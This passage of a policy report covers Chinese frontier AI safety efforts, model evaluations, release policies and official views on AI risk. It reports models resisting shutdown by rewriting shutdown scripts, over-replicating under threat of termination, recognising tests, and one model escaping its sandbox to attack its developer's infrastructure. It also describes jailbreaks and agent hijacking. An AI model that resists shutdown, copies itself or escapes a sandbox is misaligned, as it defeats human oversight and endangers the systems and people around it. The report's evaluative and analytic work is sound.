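A better objection from critics was that the test was too easy. The model's files were already on the machine, nothing protected them, and a person had asked for the copy. An AI escaping from a company would have to get very large files past security, find someone else's computers to run on, pay for them or steal access, and stay undetected. Copying a folder and starting a program is a small part of that. Because the model was told to replicate, the experiment also measured only ability and left open whether a model would do it unasked.

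A later Chinese study, which AI Safety in China highlighted in late 2025, dealt with the second problem. The researchers gave agents ordinary jobs, such as spreading work across servers, in which making some copies was legitimate. They then added pressure, such as the threat of termination, and measured how often the agents made more copies than the job needed. More than half of the 21 models exceeded the study's risk threshold. This setup is closer to a real workplace, though an agent that starts too many copies may just be bad at estimating how many servers it needs.

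Concordia tested a much newer and stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, and found that it had only a limited ability to replicate itself. A 2026 model is unlikely to be worse at copying files than a 2024 one, so the results presumably differ mostly because the tests do. "Self-replication" can mean anything from duplicating a folder to surviving on the internet while people try to shut the system down. If a treaty used the word without specifying the test, each side could choose the meaning that suited it.

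### Concordia's risk monitor

Single studies go out of date within months, so Concordia set up a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which regularly tests new models. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform tracks cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

For each risk, Concordia uses published benchmarks to score a model's dangerous capability and its safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. This index can rise even when safety improves. Suppose, as a simplification, that risk equals capability multiplied by the fraction of safety points the model missed. A model that scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety has a risk of 50 × 0.4, or 20. If its successor scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety, its risk is 80 × 0.3, or 24.

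The index was rising in the first report. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found that only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on one test of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models stayed above 80 across all the safeguard tests, which no Chinese developer's models did, nor Google's. Scores for honesty were worse, with just four models above 80 on the MASK benchmark and 30% below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or actions.

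In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that the report for the first quarter of 2026 had found a split in the trends, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect from companies' incentives. A company whose chatbot explains how to make a poison faces angry customers and regulators. To get a filing number and launch, a Chinese company has to show that its chatbot refuses forbidden questions, but regulators don't withhold the number because a model resists being switched off.

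Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. By August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New tests may account for part of the increase. Even so, the Shanghai laboratory's reassuring results from 2025 are now too old to rely on.

### An outside test of DeepSeek

In November 2026 Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. A full outside assessment of a leading developer's model, made at the developer's request, was new for China. The two agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings.

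Concordia tested DeepSeek's model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April version, two Chinese rivals (Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and might help people with laboratory troubleshooting that would otherwise take training.

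The findings on control were less reassuring. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. Guardrails cut that to 12%. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points.

The figures with guardrails would matter most for a closed model, but DeepSeek releases its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without guardrails. The 40% figure therefore describes how some people's copies may behave.

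Concordia qualifies both shutdown figures by noting that the model often recognised it was being tested, particularly on the benchmark for resisting shutdown. Knowing this may have made it behave better, or it may have treated the test as a puzzle and looked for a clever solution. Nobody can tell which from the score alone. Concordia used only the model's public interface, so it could not look inside the model for signs of what it was doing.

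The assessment is good evidence that an independent Chinese group can publish unflattering results about a national champion. It is also some evidence about DeepSeek, which paid for a report it could not control. But the assessment came out three months after the version it describes, judging by the model's number, and the model was behind the frontier.

### How much do officials listen?

The argument that these researchers have influence is based on their access to policymakers. Singer and colleagues see the creation of CnAISDA as a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophe for years. They also see signs in a 2025 speech by Xi that the group may be shaping how the leadership thinks. Ideas that a handful of scientists discussed in the late 2010s now appear in official documents. TC260, for example, put Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, in charge of its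 AI safety working group and has since added shutdown resistance and deception to its framework.

The opposing view is that ministries with other priorities make the decisions. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the science ministry have shaped China's AI rules, and CnAISDA has no power over them. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly to gain a seat in international discussions. If so, the association could achieve its main purpose without changing any domestic rules.

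Even with Zhou as chair, TC260's working group prioritized more immediate problems over frontier risk in its first year, and official testing has had similar priorities. In July 2026 the authorities began building a new safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen 2026) describes its concerns as data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT invites companies to register for its own assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. Tests of dangerous capabilities are still mostly done by laboratories and Concordia, which can publish scores but can't act on them.

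The researchers do not always push against the state's interests. When Fu presented CnAISDA to foreign readers in February 2025, she defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who had warned that releasing increasingly powerful ones could end in catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems. Many Western researchers agree with her, though her position is also the one that best suits China's AI companies.

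On balance, the sceptics are closer to the truth about who decides. These groups have made it much harder for Chinese officials to say they were never told about loss of control, but the groups are not known to have stopped or delayed any model. Their influence could grow suddenly, though. Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI incident could quickly shift officials' attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. Officials who needed a threshold and a set of tests at short notice would find both already available in Chinese from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai.

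## Do Chinese developers hold back dangerous models?

No Chinese regulator has made the Shanghai laboratory's red lines binding, so the decision to withhold a dangerous model usually falls to the company that built it. In 2024 and 2025 the big developers signed promises of caution but published very little evidence that they were keeping them. In 2026 several began to delay or cut down their strongest models.

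### Promises on paper

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This amounts to a promise to pause, though each company chooses its own threshold.

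Z.ai did not keep to the timetable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve published policies, some from as late as September 2025, but none from a Chinese company. The list includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, so companies outside the United States were able to publish one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers and names a dated framework for each of the five American ones, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

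The domestic pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024 was less demanding. Signatories promised measures such as safety teams, adversarial testing and more transparency, but they did not promise to withhold a model. They were quickly catching up with US developers at the time. A month later, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

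DeepSeek was missing from the pledge's second round but may still have done some of the pledged work. Digitimes, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Its scope and date are unknown. Experts told the *Post* that Chinese companies keep such findings private to avoid damaging market confidence. American developers, by contrast, have an incentive to publish their risk assessments, which help them raise money.

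Whether a Chinese developer signed a safety pledge has been a poor guide to what it did later. DeepSeek dropped out of the pledge, then paid for Concordia's outside assessment and published the most detailed release policy of any Chinese developer. Z.ai made the strictest promise but still had no framework a year and a half later.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

In the summer of 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

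The concern was reasonable. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

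In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. "Emergent" is somewhat misleading, since Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Z.ai must have expected the ability to improve, though the speed may well have been a surprise.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after the initial run on huge amounts of text. Post-training alone more than doubled its scores on exploitation benchmarks. A pause agreement that capped only the initial runs would have allowed GLM-5.3.

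After two weeks of evaluation with its partners, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this release with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. Z.ai's restriction was temporary, and the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after the release.

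### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It requires separate approval for online services and downloadable weights, so DeepSeek could offer a model on its website but judge it not safe enough to release for download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy in English.

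For each of the four risks, DeepSeek places a model on one of three levels.

| Level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, apply strict safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
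| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Get the committee's approval, and find a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

Before DeepSeek openly releases any model, it must test the model without the filters it runs on its own servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

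DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who release it. But the people who make the final decision all work for DeepSeek, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

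A model's level can also change when a rival releases a new model. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 60. A DeepSeek model that scores 40 is at L2. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 45, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is partly reasonable, since a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

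DeepSeek seems aware of the problem. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one. The red lines should also be more stable than the levels, since DeepSeek refers to the red lines in the second version of the Shanghai laboratory's framework. However, the policy requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and above.

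The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have been at L1 for all four risks, because Concordia found its dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could therefore have released it under the standard procedure, even though the model often rewrote shutdown scripts in Concordia's tests. Comparing a model's capabilities with its rivals' is a poor test for loss of control, because a less capable model can still behave worse.

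The main limitation for a pause is that these conditions apply only to release. DeepSeek could build an L3 model, keep its weights private and use it to develop a successor without violating them.

### MiniMax trims its flagship

On the day DeepSeek published its policy, the Shanghai company MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) relays MiniMax's report that, in tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported break. In the company's tests, M4 also chained vulnerabilities together to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences.

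MiniMax reduced some of the cyber abilities in the public version of M4. A separate edition will go only to approved security research institutions in China. The company has promised to publish the weights once its own staff and outside testers have checked M4's safety, which it hopes will take only a few weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026). In the meantime, customers can pay to use M4 online.

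Removing an ability from the public version is a more serious step than a delay, if users can't easily train it back in. But MiniMax is not cautious about everything. Its launch page lists "RSI", the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, among the areas where M4 leads Chinese and open models. TC260 had called for vigilance about self-improving AI less than three months earlier.

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions too. Ma's article appeared in the state-run *Global Times* and quotes an academic who calls the tighter rules "self-initiated" and insists that China is not abandoning open source. The state is evidently willing to take some credit for the companies' caution, which at least suggests that it doesn't object.

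### What foreign governments found

Outside tests show what these companies were releasing before the new restrictions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June 2026, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It tested American models without the outer filters used in the public versions, to measure the models' full abilities. Some results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) are below, in per cent.

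| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

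GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on the public science test but trailed badly on the unpublished programming test. Most models now score so well on the science questions that they leave little room for a gap, and developers can also tune a model to a test they have seen. Both are reasons for some suspicion of Chinese companies' own benchmark tables. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI had built itself.

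Two private security firms reported stronger results. Graphistry and Semgrep each found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These findings don't necessarily conflict with CAISI's, because CAISI's harder tests required a model to exploit a flaw, and GLM-5.3 also lagged behind its American rivals at that task.

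CAISI tested safeguards separately, this time with the American models' public filters switched on. It sent 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But the model refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about a quarter, but an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose.

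GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over an agent. None of the public attacks succeeded.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result is running code of the model's choice on the target. K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did it in 20 on average.

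The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The simulation had no active defenders, which made it an easier target than most companies. Still, K3 could evidently take over a small and badly protected network by itself if someone gave it initial access.

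K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot uploaded the full weights four days later. Either Moonshot thought K3's abilities were too weak to justify waiting, or the findings mattered little to its decision.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Because Chinese developers trail the frontier, they rarely have to decide whether to release a model that poses unprecedented dangers. This limits how much anyone can infer from this behaviour.

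| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* update, November 2025 | Open-weight models and leading closed ones | Less than a year |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability and GPT-5.2's | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's cyber ability and Claude Opus 4.6's | About 4 months |
| Webster, August 2026 | Leading open Chinese models and leading American ones, by Silicon Valley consensus | About 6 months |
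| DeepSeek's founder, May 2026 | Effect of China's shortage of computing power | 2 years |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers open-weight models from every country, but the strongest have mostly been Chinese. The CAISI figures measure the time between the release dates of models with similar scores, so Chinese models were further behind those that American laboratories were still testing. The founder's estimate of two years, which he gave to investors, concerns a disadvantage in hardware, and the gap between models could be smaller.

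A gap of four to six months leaves defenders little time to fix software before attackers get a new tool. Import AI (2026) quotes a warning from Britain's institute that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. If American developers stopped at some level of capability and Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, the Chinese developers would reach that level within about half a year. They would then have to decide whether to stop, and whether to publish the weights.

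### Why nobody can recall the weights

A company that finds a danger in its online service can switch the service off, but it can't disable open weights after release, because thousands of people have their own copies of the files. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that people have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. Users can also remove a model's refusals, as TC260 has warned, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

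A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. This argument is more convincing for M4 than for GLM-5.3. At one byte per parameter, M4's weights take up about 2,700 gigabytes, which would fill about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need only four or five such chips, including room for working memory, so a criminal group could run it on a single rented eight-chip server.

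If two governments agreed to a pause in 2028, they could stop new training runs, but everyone else would still have access to the best weights released by then. Those models could even improve during the pause, because anyone with the skill and enough chips could download one and post-train it further. GLM-5.3 showed how much a developer can add to an existing base model this way.

A party caught training a forbidden model can still lock it away, but publishing the weights cannot be undone, so a threat to retaliate is useful only before they are released. An agreement would therefore need rules on both training and releases, in place before models reached the dangerous level.

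Open models are easier for a suspicious foreign government to examine. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without help or permission from Z.ai or Beijing. If China's best models become closed, American officials will know less about them, just when they might want to know whether China is keeping its word.

### Why Beijing still allows open releases

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness". The next of his four points was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and at the end of the speech he warned about loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) cites the point about risk to disagree with the many listeners who thought Xi was endorsing open weights regardless of risk. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance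 them.

Openness has clear benefits for China. The country is short of computing power, so it gains when developers elsewhere improve its models and run them on their own machines. Domestic chipmakers can tune their products to published weights. Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run an open model offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off. Developing countries that build on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards, which the legal scholar Zhang Huibin approvingly calls "using technology to carry rules".

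Companies have their own commercial reasons to release models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said DeepSeek's success showed that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from online access. He said Zhipu also had to release its models openly to enter the American market, because Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service.

Webster argues that Beijing could stop a release if it wanted to, so it must have judged the risk from models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, since China's internet is already under heavy surveillance, but a cyber disaster or proof that AI could help create a pathogen might. Chinese experts also told him that dangerous behaviour would probably appear in American models first, giving Beijing time to block similar releases at home. If officials are relying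 on that, China will probably hold back models only after an American incident, and since Chinese models trail by four to six months, officials would not have long to act.

Some Chinese scholars want rules before then. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open models would only need to file them. Frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and models that bear on national security would mostly stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban the release of any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the ban on weights that could help find vulnerabilities would have blocked GLM-5.3.

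This "tiered governance" is not law. But by late July an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea to a general audience, and the Ministry of Commerce had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In early July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts had warned a regulatory shift might be imminent.

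### What the export controls cover

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft adds 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

The CCTV account Yuyuan Tantian said the controls would cover transferring or licensing a model abroad, or installing it on foreign servers. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports.

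On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, the account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, and that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). So far, the controls look more like a way for Beijing to block releases later than an obstacle to releases now.

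Fear of leakage explains the design of the export controls better than concern for safety does. The controls don't cover API access, so a hacker in another country could still use a dangerous model that way. They also don't apply to a hacker inside China, who would not be exporting anything. They do cover computing clusters, although learning how to build one would not enable a foreigner to start an epidemic. The commerce ministry is in charge of the controls, which also points to fear of leakage. At its meetings with companies, officials suggested making the leakage or theft of AI technology a national security offence. In 2020, the ministries used the same catalogue to restrict exports of recommendation algorithms while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

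The safety explanation has some merit. A developer can shut off access to an API but can't recall weights it has released, so a regulator worried about misuse would also treat the two differently. Whatever the motive, the controls would give Beijing a procedure for stopping an open release before it happens, which the filing system does not clearly provide. Officials could use that procedure for safety, but it would not restrict training.

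### Is a delay of weeks a sacrifice?

A short delay is weak evidence of sincerity, because almost any company would lose little by it. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lag, and the delay brought Z.ai publicity as a company whose model was too powerful to release at once. MiniMax may even make money from its delay, because customers who want M4 in the meantime have to pay MiniMax for access. Companies also keep weights private for purely commercial reasons. Webster thinks this is most likely why Alibaba offers its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through an API.

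Suppose a company that cared about safety would delay with probability 0.9, and one that cared only about profit would delay with probability 0.6. An observer who initially put the chance that the company cared about safety at 0.30 should raise it to 0.39 after the delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence about the company's motives, and even weaker evidence about the Chinese government's, unless officials were behind it. They could have been, since the commerce ministry had called in Zhipu and other companies to discuss limits, but the ministry seems to have been concerned mostly with leaks.

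American developers should be judged the same way. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. These delays are also short, but they apply to training, so they are closer to what a pause would require than anything Z.ai, DeepSeek or MiniMax has announced.

The Chinese measures are more useful as preparation for a pause. A company that has tested a model without its filters, limited access to trusted partners and given a committee the power to refuse a release would find it easier to obey an order to stop. DeepSeek could also lose users by following its policy. If it builds a model that matches the best closed ones at hacking and finds no safety margin, it will have to keep the weights private, while rivals with looser rules may publish theirs.

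## Which AI risks matter most to China's leaders?

Some companies now delay releases voluntarily, but the Communist Party leadership would order the whole industry to stop only for reasons that matter to the Party. The speeches and essays of Xi Jinping and his ministers are the best available guide to those reasons. These texts are hard to interpret because the leaders rarely rank the dangers they name, and the key words have more than one meaning.

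### What Xi has said, and to whom

Before 2026, outsiders learned about Xi's views on AI mostly from summaries of Politburo study sessions. CSET explains that the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Party officials, holds one roughly every six weeks. At each session, an outside expert lectures on a single subject and Xi gives a speech. The Politburo devoted a session to AI in October 2018 and did not do so again until April 2025.

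| Date | Audience | What Xi said about AI's risks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo | China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| November 2025 | Politburo, in a session on governing the internet | He seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control online than as a threat to it |
| January 2026 | Politburo, in a session on future technologies | He warned of loss of control |
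| 8 July 2026 | Chinese scientists | AI is an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference, with foreign guests | Measures against loss of control must keep improving |

The November entry is the least certain, because CSET's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* infers it from an official summary. The change of tone in July is clearer. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes it as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

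Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the conference speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thinks the January warning was about future technologies in general. *The Economist*'s *Technological trade-offs* dates the change to an early 2026 speech in which Xi raised a possible technical loss of control over frontier AI. If both mean the January session, they disagree only about whether Xi was referring to AI specifically or to future technologies in general. Either way, he raised loss of control with Party colleagues six months before he mentioned it to foreigners.

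*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the official text of the conference speech, places the warning about loss of control just before the closing pledge of cooperation. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) gives a more literal translation, in which the faster AI develops, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve. Xi wants safeguards to keep up with AI development but doesn't suggest slowing it.

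Xi also asked countries to take "inherent and secondary" risks seriously. Inherent risks come from flaws in the models and their data, and secondary risks come from how people use AI. Arcesati thinks the distinction could mean that Xi worries about how models are designed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi made safety part of his second main point, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it briefly alongside other topics.

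In the same paragraph, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Sheehan reads as a dig at the United States. Xi's discussion of risk therefore covers both American restrictions and human control of AI.

Even vague remarks by Xi have practical effects. Officials quote them in disputes over regulation, and scientists quote them in grant applications, so a researcher who wants money to study shutdown resistance can now cite Xi.

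### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed essay on AI on 13 September 2026 in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) calls it an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security apparatus. Chen lists six risks, shown below in his order. He does not discuss a pause, so the last column is an inference from his descriptions.

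| Risk | Chen's concern | Would a halt to frontier training reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism | Hardly, since existing models are good enough |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make complex attacks cheaper and easier | Yes, by delaying stronger models |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies mine Chinese data, and Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products | Hardly |
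| Technological monopoly | Some countries use entity lists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back | No, and it could preserve the American lead |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind the technology | Partly, by giving lawmakers time |
| Military change | Whoever uses AI best gains the initiative in war | Partly, though armies could still deploy existing models |

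None of the six risks on Chen's list is a model escaping human control. The day after his essay appeared, TC260, which also works under the CAC, released its framework, which does describe models that resist shutdown and deceive testers. Chen runs an intelligence service, so he naturally looks for enemies, and a model can malfunction without an enemy causing it. But he is also a minister, so his list is probably better evidence of the leadership's priorities than a technical committee's framework.

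Chen worries most about what AI could do to the Party. According to Lee, Chen warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Chen proposes stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) says the purpose is the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

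The entry on cyberattacks comes closest to describing a frontier risk. Chen, China's security minister, treats two American models as the start of a new phase in hacking, and his concern depends on how capable the best models are. A proposal to limit models with dangerous cyber abilities would therefore address a risk he has said he fears.

### How *anquan* misleads in both directions

English readers of these texts depend on how the translator rendered *anquan*. In the official English version of Xi's speech, AI should be "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. Both Chinese phrases begin with *anquan*, and the extra adjective in the second translates a different word that means "reliable".

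Translating *anquan* as "safety" can make a text about politics look like one about frontier risk. For example, the rules on AI companions forbid chatbots from inducing minors to imitate "unsafe behaviours". *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that in Chinese regulations the phrase can include support for independent journalism or civil society, whereas an English reader would more likely think of self-harm.

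Translating *anquan* as "security" can be just as misleading, because it can make a text about accidents seem to be about espionage. In the speech, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. If the translators had chosen "safety", the question would have sounded much like one from a Western AI safety researcher. In 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision that called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. A specialist interviewed by China Media Project thought this was the first time such a high-level document had used the term for public safety rather than for controlling content, a change that the translation "AI security" would have hidden.

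The official English version of Xi's speech also shifts the balance from growth toward safety, making him sound slightly more cautious than in the original. In Chinese, he says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, whereas in English he says that it "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

"Control" is nearly as ambiguous. Sheehan writes that in the 2010s "controllable" AI vaguely meant technology under the state's control. Explicit concern about humans losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the term for industrial systems that go wrong. The phrase "always under human control" is more specific. Sheehan traces it to a 2021 ethics document from an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Xi's global initiative on AI included it two years later.

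*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, says Xi warned that AI could escape human control. This is a reasonable interpretation, because Xi referred specifically to human control earlier in the speech. But the warning MIRI quotes mentions only "loss of control", and Sheehan cautions that Xi does not always mean loss of human control by that phrase. The harm a passage describes is a safer guide to whether it concerns frontier risk than the translator's choice of words. For example, a passage about shutdown commands concerns frontier risk, while one about rumours does not.

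### Control and speed

Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In China, Lee argues, the main tension is between control and speed, because officials want AI to spread through the economy quickly without weakening the Party's command of information, data and social order.

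This tension roughly follows ministry lines. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security favor control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry (MIIT) favor speed. The latter two are central to carrying out AI Plus, the State Council's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy and government. The plan aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

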